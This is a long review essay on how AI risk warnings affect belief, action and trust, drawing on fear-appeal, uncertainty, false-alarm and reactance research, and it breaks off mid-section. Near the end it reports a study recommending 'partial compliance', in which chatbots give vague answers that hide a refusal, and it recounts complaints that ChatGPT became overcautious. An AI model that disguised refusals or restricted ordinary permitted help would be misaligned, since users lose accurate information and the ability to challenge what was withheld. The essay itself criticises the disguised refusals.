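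In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning to rate nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a reading. Each person was randomly assigned either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but chance could explain the shift. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only very large differences between the texts.

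The experts found an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell the most convincing of the four. Some of them objected to the quality of evidence in the readings. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that trends on a graph can't be used to predict the future. Readers who can check an argument may therefore think less of someone who gives a vivid but loosely argued warning, although Field did not measure this.

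Field also suggests that experts are often sceptical because they don't know the research. Only 21% of them knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. Even that link may partly reflect worried people having more reason to read about the subject.

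### From worry to action

A warning about AI can substantially change what people believe about it but only slightly change what they want done about it. In May 2024, American researchers gave people a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI in jobs, health care, public safety and education. A comparison group read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, twice as much as the benefits article raised them. It increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article did not reduce that support.

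This experiment had about 3,000 participants, but the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. The people left in the article groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the comparison group, which could account for part of the difference.

Moving people from wanting a policy to acting on it seems harder still. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, and others read no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points.

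The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three petitions. People who had read the pessimistic statement were not significantly more willing to sign one than people who had read nothing. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the petition website, which was linked at the end of the survey. That gap is a reason to be careful with Seismic's ranking, which relies on people's own predictions of what would move them to act.

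The effect on policy views did not last either. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, those who had read the pessimistic statement no longer differed from the rest in how much intervention they wanted. A single short message is a weak test, since real campaigns repeat their messages, and an American election took place between the two surveys. The statements were also about jobs, so the results don't show how people would react to a warning of catastrophe.

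The pessimistic statement made people mention job losses more often, but mainly those who had started out optimistic. Perhaps those who were already pessimistic had little room to become more so. At least in this survey, people did not simply reject a warning because it contradicted their opinion. This differs from the earlier research on genetically modified food, in which people with firm views mostly interpreted news to fit those views.

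If AI catastrophe fails to move people because it feels remote, making it feel closer might help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed an AI system meant to make other risks feel closer. It asks a person about their life and writes the beginning of a story in which the risk has become real for them. The person then continues the story for about six minutes while the system suggests phrases. For instance, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train doctors.

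The researchers tested the system on science funding with 1,007 people and on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Writing a story made both risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. People who wrote about a delayed appointment were not significantly more supportive of science funding than people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

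So a risk can come to feel personal without much change in the policies people want. The effect on policy views was larger for satellites, which the researchers consider a less polarising subject, and AI could belong with either the more or the less polarising subjects. A campaign that used such a tool would also be using AI to frighten people about AI. The experiments don't show what participants would think of the campaigners if they noticed this.

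### Fear with nothing to do

Health researchers have studied frightening messages, called fear appeals, for more than half a century. Their main lesson is that people also need to know what to do. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 papers, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. Some appeals included an efficacy message, which assures people that they can take the recommended action and that it will work. The average effect was 0.43 with an efficacy message and 0.21 without one.

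Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that frightening messages worked best when they gave people a strong sense of efficacy. When fear was strong and efficacy weak, people were most likely to react defensively, for example by avoiding the message or denying the danger. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reviewed only the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

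These researchers disagree about how bad it is for a warning to leave out advice on what to do. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, so their evidence suggests that a warning without advice still does some good, though less than one with advice. Witte and Allen's results suggest that such a warning drives some people into denial. Both could be right, since a message can move its audience in the intended direction on average while driving some people into denial.

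Many AI warnings are close to the worst case for a fear appeal, because readers can do little about the threat. Most fear-appeal research is about health behaviours that individuals control, such as smoking, where the person who quits gets the benefit. No reader can provide the "global priority" called for in the 2023 extinction statement. Using AI less, the obvious personal precaution, does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and one person's vote or petition signature does little.

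An efficacy message about AI would have to name something an ordinary person can do, such as writing to a particular legislator about a particular bill before the vote. It would also have to give an honest reason to think this helps, perhaps a case in which letters changed a vote. Naming an action may not be enough on its own. Battiston and colleagues showed petitions to people who had read a pessimistic statement and found no significant rise in their willingness to sign, but the study gave participants no reason to believe a petition would change anything.

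A warning that gives individuals nothing to do can still be worth giving if it is meant for legislators, or if people have a right to know about the danger. But it is likely to produce more worry than action. People who feel frightened and helpless may come to resent whoever made them feel that way. The fear-appeal studies don't show whether this happens, because they measured whether people followed the advice and not what they thought of the adviser.

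### Who has measured trust?

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, did ask about trust. In spring 2024, they gave 1,491 Americans three short news items, one each on language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half the participants read about advances in AI, and the other half read about other science. After each item, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided."

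People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones in every field. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations for medicine, 0.75 for language and 1.22 for relationships. But the items differed in more than whether they involved AI. On relationships, one group read about chatbot companions, a product that might replace a partner, while the other read about a finding on the brain chemistry of love. The medical items were better matched, since both described new ways to fight cancer, and they showed the smallest gap. The items were not warnings, and the survey asked about trust in the technology, not in the people who wrote the items.

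The mock-news experiment of May 2024 found a possible side effect of warnings. Reading about AI's risks moved people slightly, by 0.22 points out of seven, towards thinking that science replaces old problems with new ones and away from thinking that it can overcome almost any problem. This is closer to a fall in optimism about science than to a fall in trust, which is how the researchers treat it, because someone can think that science creates problems and still believe what scientists say about them.

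Very few experiments have varied who gives the warning. In 2025, American researchers attributed claims about AI's effect on the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. The closest to a direct test is an April 2026 online experiment with 635 Chinese adults, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Participants read about a visible or invisible AI risk from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or well-known science communicators. Zhang measured their trust in AI and in science before and after reading, and how credible they found the information.

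The dataset's description gives the design but no results. With 635 people divided among six sources, each group has only about 106, so a full analysis could detect only fairly large differences between sources. The sources also do not include a campaign group or an employee who has resigned. Zhang measured trust in science as a whole, not in the particular scientist who gave the warning.

The table shows how seldom researchers have asked about the speaker:

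| Study | What people judged after the message | Trust measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI's dangers and benefits | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message was the best reason to act | None |
| Kestin and Soares | The probability of catastrophe and its priority | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | Government intervention, policies and petitions | Governments, parties, unions and tech tycoons |
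| Nikolova and Angrisani | A new technology or scientific finding | The technology or finding |
| Zhang | The credibility of the information | AI and science |

None of these studies shows whether people who warn about AI lose trust by doing so. Most measure concern about AI or support for policy instead.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give four groups the same warning of catastrophe, attributed to the head of an AI company, an employee who had resigned, a university scientist or a campaign group. A fifth group would read about something else. Before and after reading, everyone would answer questions about the danger, rules for AI, and the competence and honesty of all four speakers. With about 400 people per group (2,000 in total), the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups.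 If the warning gave a date, the researchers could survey the same people again after it had passed.

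## Do uncertainty and false alarms cost a warner trust?

If a warning includes a date and turns out to be wrong, whoever gave it may look foolish or dishonest. People who warn about AI could guard against this by saying how unsure they are. Many are reluctant to, because a warning full of doubts might not persuade anyone, and listeners may mistake doubt for incompetence.

### Does admitting uncertainty weaken a message?

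For statistics, the fear that admitting uncertainty costs trust seems exaggerated. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people, some saw the figure with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others saw it with a note that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

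Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague note lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in those people by 0.21. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since people had just learned that it was less exact than it looked.

The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment answered questions. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did.

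Warnings are about the future, so a forecast is a closer test. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 2,309 British adults figures for COVID-19 deaths in May 2020. Some read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and some of these also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Neither the range nor a vague note about uncertainty changed people's trust in the source. In a larger study across 12 countries, which used figures for current hospital admissions, the vague note lowered trust in the source very slightly, but the range did not. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either study.

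People's reactions vary more than these averages show. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges made a source seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants in a group of earlier studies, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

The results probably apply to some statements about AI, such as estimates of how many jobs it will replace, but they apply less well to statements about extinction. A statistician's range comes from data, whereas uncertainty about extinction comes largely from disagreement among experts. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, note that people react worst to this kind of uncertainty.

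### Persuading now or being believed later

Wynne's study of the Cumbrian farmers had no comparison group who heard the same wrong forecast in less certain terms. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" drive infections down. Everyone then read that a week later the most reliable study put the figure nearer 40%.

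The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the bad news, but ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among people who had read the confident version. Their willingness to get vaccinated also fell further.

The true figure of 40% was outside the range of 50% to 70%, so the cautious announcement was wrong too. It still did less damage, perhaps because the representative had admitted that some things might not be known yet. But the two announcements differed in several ways, so we can't tell whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises limited the damage.

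In December 2020, Stedtnitz and her coauthors gave 2,165 British residents a figure for a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or safety, with or without a range. They later gave them an updated figure at the bad end of that range. At first, the range did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine. After the update about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing than those who had seen only a single figure. When the update was about side effects, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the experiment changed fewer things at once, it is cleaner evidence that a range softens the effect of bad news, but the researchers did not measure trust in the speaker.

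People can also lose trust in a forecaster while still believing in the thing forecast. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which investors lost trust in forecasters who ignored uncertainty and were wrong, but kept their money in the investment. Similarly, people might stop listening to someone whose AI forecast failed but continue to worry about AI.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Telling people plainly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen says that hesitancy caused by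 openness is based on reasons, so authorities can still respond to it.

A health authority that expects to run many campaigns can give up some acceptance now in return for trust later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frankness lowers acceptance by 4 percentage points today and raises it by 1 point in each later campaign. The gains make up for the loss after four more campaigns. But someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few years may see little use in being believed in 2040, and so is more tempted to leave out the doubts. Listeners who realise this have a reason to discount what they hear. Petersen's results suggest that the temptation is partly a mistake, since vagueness did not persuade people even in the short run.

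In AI warnings, the equivalent of a vaccine's drawbacks would be the weak points in the case for danger, such as the lack of any precedent. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a warner volunteers these weak points.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

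LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms in a laboratory. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised most of them whether to salt. The researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer recommended salt, and told some students the probability of freezing.

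*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation that the paper came from, gives the full results. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. In the last column of the table, 1.00 means the advice had no influence, because students followed it only as often as students without advice would have made the same choice.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
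|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as in the fable. But the computer that missed 11 of the 18 freezes got the highest average rating, even though it did not influence the students. A warner who cared only about such ratings could improve them by warning less often, including when the danger was real.

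Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the probability helped more, raising average trust from 2.49 to 2.74. They also followed the advice more often and made better decisions. The effects were modest and no lives were at stake, but the experiment suggests that explaining an alarm is better than suppressing it.

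Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. These areas may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

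Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say they took protective action. Deaths are a more objective measure than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but they also depend on many things besides whether people heeded a warning. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again.

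A missed disaster can hurt a warner's reputation much more than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with failures to warn elsewhere. The major eruption that scientists feared at La Soufrière never came, but the evacuation was judged justified in later assessments. The failures to warn before the deadly eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

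### Skill and caution

A warner with a high rate of false alarms may be bad at recognising danger, or good at it but very cautious. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory has four possible outcomes: a hit (a warning before real danger), a miss (no warning before real danger), a false alarm, and a correct all-clear.

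Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, apply this to experts who judge risks. They argue that trust depends on how well experts tell danger from safety and on how cautious they are, so a false alarm and a missed danger can have quite different effects. They report that one type of error increases trust. Only the false alarm could plausibly do that, because it shows that the expert is cautious. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, tested the approach in two experiments on eight types of event.

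An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that three evaluators each examine 100 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous:

| Evaluator | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Share of warnings that are false alarms | Skill (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 77% | 1.7 |
| Relaxed | 5 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 44% | 1.7 |
| Skilled | 9 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 31% | 3.0 |

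The measure of skill is

*d′* = *z*(share of dangerous models flagged) − *z*(share of safe models flagged),

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The cautious and relaxed evaluators are equally skilled and differ only in how much evidence they require before they raise the alarm. Someone who counted false alarms would think the relaxed evaluator more reliable, although that evaluator let five dangerous models through.

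American tornado forecasters seem to have made this kind of trade. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how they raised their threshold for warning while their skill stayed the same. They issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes.

### Why a justified warning usually looks wrong

How cautious a warner should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that a missed disaster costs 99 times as much as a needless warning, and that a warning would prevent the loss. Call the cost of a needless warning *C* and the chance of disaster *p*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × 99*C*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The two are equal when

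99*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/100.

A warning is therefore justified whenever the chance of disaster is at least 1%. More generally, if a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1/(1 + *R*). For the road managers, needless salting wasted $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $4,000 more than salting would have. *R* was 4, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

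At the 1% threshold, 99 of every 100 warnings will be followed by no harm, although each was justified. The chance that ten warnings in a row come to nothing is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. After 69 warnings, there is still about a 50% chance that no disaster has happened. If none has, the public would find it hard to tell the warner from a crank.

Stating a probability makes it easier to tell a warner who knows the subject from one who invents dangers that never arrive. If a warner gives a 1% chance of disaster and nothing happens, listeners should multiply their odds that the warner knows the subject by 0.99, which barely changes them. If the warner simply says that disaster is coming, and listeners take this to mean a 90% chance, they should multiply those odds by 0.1 when nothing happens. That one quiet outcome damages the warner's credibility more than 200 quiet outcomes would after 1% warnings.

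Stating a low probability can also backfire. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was roughly 17% to 23%, people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature forecast. Salting was the better choice at those odds, but those who saw the probability evidently thought it was too low to act on.

LeClerc suggests that warners compare a risk with its usual level. By one estimate he cites, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is only about 1.25%, which sounds low, but it is almost six times a non-smoker's. Such comparisons can make people too cautious, though, and warners can't make them for advanced AI because there is no record of how often it destroys civilisations.

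The arithmetic also doesn't settle whose losses to count. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* points out that people who issue a warning have different stakes from those who receive it. A researcher who calls for a slowdown in AI may lose little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, while someone waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover could lose a great deal. They could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about what to do. If a warner gives the probability as well as the recommendation, people can at least weigh it against what they themselves stand to lose.

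### AI warnings in retrospect

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many people remember this as OpenAI calling a weak chatbot too dangerous to release.

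OpenAI had been more careful, calling the decision an experiment and saying it wasn't sure it was right. That uncertainty mostly disappeared from the retelling, which is a problem for any warner who relies on journalists to pass on caveats. The delay can't be what prevented serious harm, because two graduate students released their own copy of the full model in August 2019 and no wave of abuse followed. The warning looks like a false alarm for GPT-2, but it looks better as a warning about language models in general. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that covert influence operations linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its later models, although they seemed to have gained little audience from it.

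Published timelines cause a similar problem. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. By the end of 2025, the group had moved its forecast for automated coding to around the early 2030s. In January 2026, the Guardian presented this as a delay to the possible destruction of humanity.

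Good forecasters change their estimates when the evidence changes, but a reader who remembers only "2027" will see a revision as a broken promise. The title of *AI 2027* made this more likely by naming the whole forecast after one possible year. Kokotajlo's own central estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out. A range of years in the title would have been harder to hold against him, though less memorable.

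People who took that revision as a sign that AI was overhyped soon had reason to reconsider. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

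This record should raise trust in people who said that AI would improve quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about people who said that AI would do terrible damage. A test can often settle a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Harm also depends on what people do with AI, what safeguards they build and whether the systems pursue the wrong goals. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI had become good at reading scans, but hospitals still wanted radiologists.

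Only some of the warnings made in 2025 and 2026 came with a time frame. Amodei's warning about AI agents and the internet covered at most the next year. He was describing what AI might be able to do, so he won't have been wrong if nobody has taken over the internet by September 2027, but many people will probably count it as a false alarm anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone has no date. It can't be proved wrong until somebody builds superintelligence, but they can't get credit for being right before then either.

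An averted harm also looks like a false alarm. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, a review of systems that predict disease outbreaks, observes that when prevention works, the lack of an outbreak can make people sceptical of the next warning. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug", which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, and then very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth, while others credited the programmers. Countries that spent much less on repairs also had few problems, which suggests that warners had overstated at least part of the danger.

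That kind of comparison will be possible for some AI risks. If only some companies adopt a safeguard, researchers can check whether the others have more incidents. It won't be possible for extinction, because no country could serve as the comparison. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, people will see what they gave up but not what the slowdown prevented, if it prevented anything.

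Warners can still give the public something to check by publishing probabilities for smaller events with clear deadlines, such as a 30% chance that an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers within a year. If about 30 of every 100 events they rate at 30% happen, people have reason to take their estimates seriously. A good record would be better evidence of their judgement than how confident they sound, though it would not prove them right about extinction.

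## When does safety messaging read as paternalistic?

People can respect someone's forecasting record and still object when that person tries to manage them. Paternalism means limiting or steering people's choices, or what they are told, for their own good and without their agreement. A seat belt law is a mild example. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings goes further, because the patient can't object to something they don't know about.

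Most proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe aren't paternalistic in this sense. A ban on building superintelligence would restrict a few companies to protect everyone else, and even John Stuart Mill, the best-known critic of paternalism, thought preventing harm to others could justify limiting someone's freedom. The charge fits better when a chatbot won't tell an adult about the risks of a drug they have already decided to take, or when officials hold back bad news because they think people couldn't cope with it. It may also fit a campaigner who decides the public isn't ready to hear what she fears.

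### Why commands annoy people

Reactance is the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews how people respond to this urge. Some do the forbidden thing, such as drinking after reading a warning about alcohol. Others regain their sense of freedom by denying the danger or thinking less of whoever gave the message, so a bossy warning could make people trust its source less.

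For decades researchers inferred reactance from the failure of a message, because the psychologists who proposed the theory doubted that anyone could measure it directly. Dillard and Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance*, measured it in two studies, one using messages that urged people to floss and the other using messages that urged students to drink less. They asked participants how angry the message made them and had them write down their thoughts, then counted the critical ones. Anger and critical thoughts worked best as a single measure, and together they explained how a threat to freedom affected people's attitudes and intentions. In 2013 Stephen Rains combined 20 studies with 4,942 participants and reached the same conclusion about how to measure reactance. Reynolds-Tylus cites his analysis as evidence that phrases such as "you must" and "it is impossible to deny" provoke reactance.

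Controlling language reliably increases reactance, but the effect is small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between the two, so wording accounted for about 4% of the variation in reactance. Controlling language correlated with anger at 0.21, and anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23. If controlling language affected persuasion only through anger, the effect would be about −0.05, the product of those two correlations.

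*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that reactance consistently made people less persuaded, but that the link was weak. Adding more forceful phrases to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

The following pair is an illustration. Neither message comes from a real product or study. Both contain the same fact and the same advice:

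| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Controlling | Chatbots sometimes give wrong doses that sound right. You must stop trusting them about medication. Nobody can deny the danger. Always ask a pharmacist. |
| Choice-respecting | Chatbots sometimes give wrong doses that sound right. If you ask one about medication, consider checking the dose with a pharmacist. It's up to you. |

Reminding people at the end of a message that the choice is theirs may help, but the evidence is mixed. Reynolds-Tylus describes two experiments in which this reminder made people feel less threatened, though in one of them it worked only after a forceful message. In a third experiment, on radio advertisements for organ donation, a much shorter reminder made no difference. Giving people more than one option also looks promising. In a study of skin cancer messages, students felt less threatened when they could choose between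 sunscreen and protective clothing than when they read about sunscreen alone.

### What a command changed, and what it didn't

On 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson announced Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown with the words "You must stay at home". Krpan and Dolan (2021), in *You Must Stay at Home!*, tested whether commands like this backfire. Their largest experiment took place that autumn, with 1,969 people in Britain:

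1. Participants read six recommendations, such as washing their hands often and staying two metres from others outdoors, and picked one they could follow better.
2. One group read nothing more. Another read a request to do their best over the next few days, with a reminder that they were not obliged to. The last group read that they "absolutely must" follow the recommendation under every circumstance.
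3. Everyone rated how threatened and angry they felt and how far they intended to comply.
4. On the third day afterwards, they reported how often they had followed the recommendation.

| Average answer | Recommendations only | Request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.85 | 2.91 | 4.51 |
| Anger at the message (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 2.34 | 3.51 |
| Intention to comply (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 6.38 | 5.74 |
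| Reported compliance (0 to 4) | 1.87 | 2.04 | 1.83 |

The command clearly annoyed people. They were still more willing to comply than people who read only the recommendations, but less willing than those who read a polite request. The differences in reported compliance were not statistically significant once Krpan and Dolan corrected for the number of tests they ran. An experimenter who measured only anger would have concluded that the command failed, while measuring only behaviour would have suggested that the wording hardly mattered.

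Krpan and Dolan also asked participants how hostile they felt towards the study, since people can direct reactance at its source. The command made no significant difference to this either. This was the experiment's closest measure of trust in a speaker, but it was only a rough one, because people who find an online survey useless have not necessarily stopped trusting a government.

These studies apply best to messages about people's own use of AI. The 2023 open letter asked AI labs to pause, which didn't restrict what ordinary readers could do. But reactance theory also covers the freedom to make up one's own mind, and a campaigner can threaten that freedom without telling anyone what to do, by implying that only a fool could disagree. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth leaves readers less room to judge the risk for themselves than an estimate would, although nobody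 seems to have tested whether it provokes reactance.

### How people react when a chatbot refuses

A refusal limits people's choices more directly than any warning. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate chatbot responses to questions that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. Someone who asks for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. The researchers gave each participant a purpose to imagine and showed them a response in one of five styles:

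- a full answer
- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal that gave a reason
- a refusal that offered information on a safer, related topic
- "partial compliance", a vague and general answer with no sign that the chatbot was refusing anything

Participants rated full answers highest, even when playing someone with a harmful purpose, and flat refusals lowest. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason or an alternative fell in between, and giving a reason improved ratings of the chatbot's transparency more than its other ratings.

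The researchers recommend partial compliance and write that it respects users' autonomy, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of it as "creating an illusion of compliance". A user who doesn't realise that the chatbot has held something back can't challenge the decision or look elsewhere. This is paternalism in the stricter sense, because it controls what people are told without their knowledge. Participants didn't learn that the vague answers were disguised refusals, so their ratings can't show how users would feel after finding out. A chatbot might keep much of the benefit by being open about what it withholds, for example by saying that it will explain how a poison works but not how to make it. The study didn't test that, and participants were asked about satisfaction, frustration and future use rather than trust.

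Refusals can be most hurtful when people come to a chatbot for comfort. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) quotes users who found such refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". One user described a safety warning suddenly interrupting an empathetic conversation. Ni and Yang want chatbots to explain their limits before a crisis, offer a choice of next steps, and make clear that the limit comes from the system's design, not from anything the user did. The paper is a proposal with no new data, so it can't show how common these experiences are or whether a gentler refusal would be as safe.

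In 2025 OpenAI was criticized for making ChatGPT too permissive, and then for making it too restrictive. In August the parents of Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI made the chatbot more cautious about emotional topics, and many adults complained that it had become worse. On 14 October Sam Altman wrote on X that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had reduced the serious risks and could now relax the rules. He also promised to "treat adult users like adults", including by allowing erotica for verified adults from December, a change OpenAI later postponed. The next day he added that the company was not the "elected moral police of the world", but would still refuse things that harm others and would treat users in a crisis differently.

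Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, answered in the New York Times that the public needed evidence that the risks had been reduced, not just the company's word. His objection shows why respecting adults' choices doesn't automatically win trust. A company may look patronising or worried about lawsuits when it restricts its product, yet still be suspected of wanting more customers if it lifts the restrictions.

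### Is lower trust damage or better judgement?

A warning inside a product can lower users' trust in it, which may be what the warning should do. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The others read a series of cards that each explained a risk and gave an example of a health conversation that had gone wrong. Some of these groups read about risks specific to health, and some also read why language models make such mistakes.

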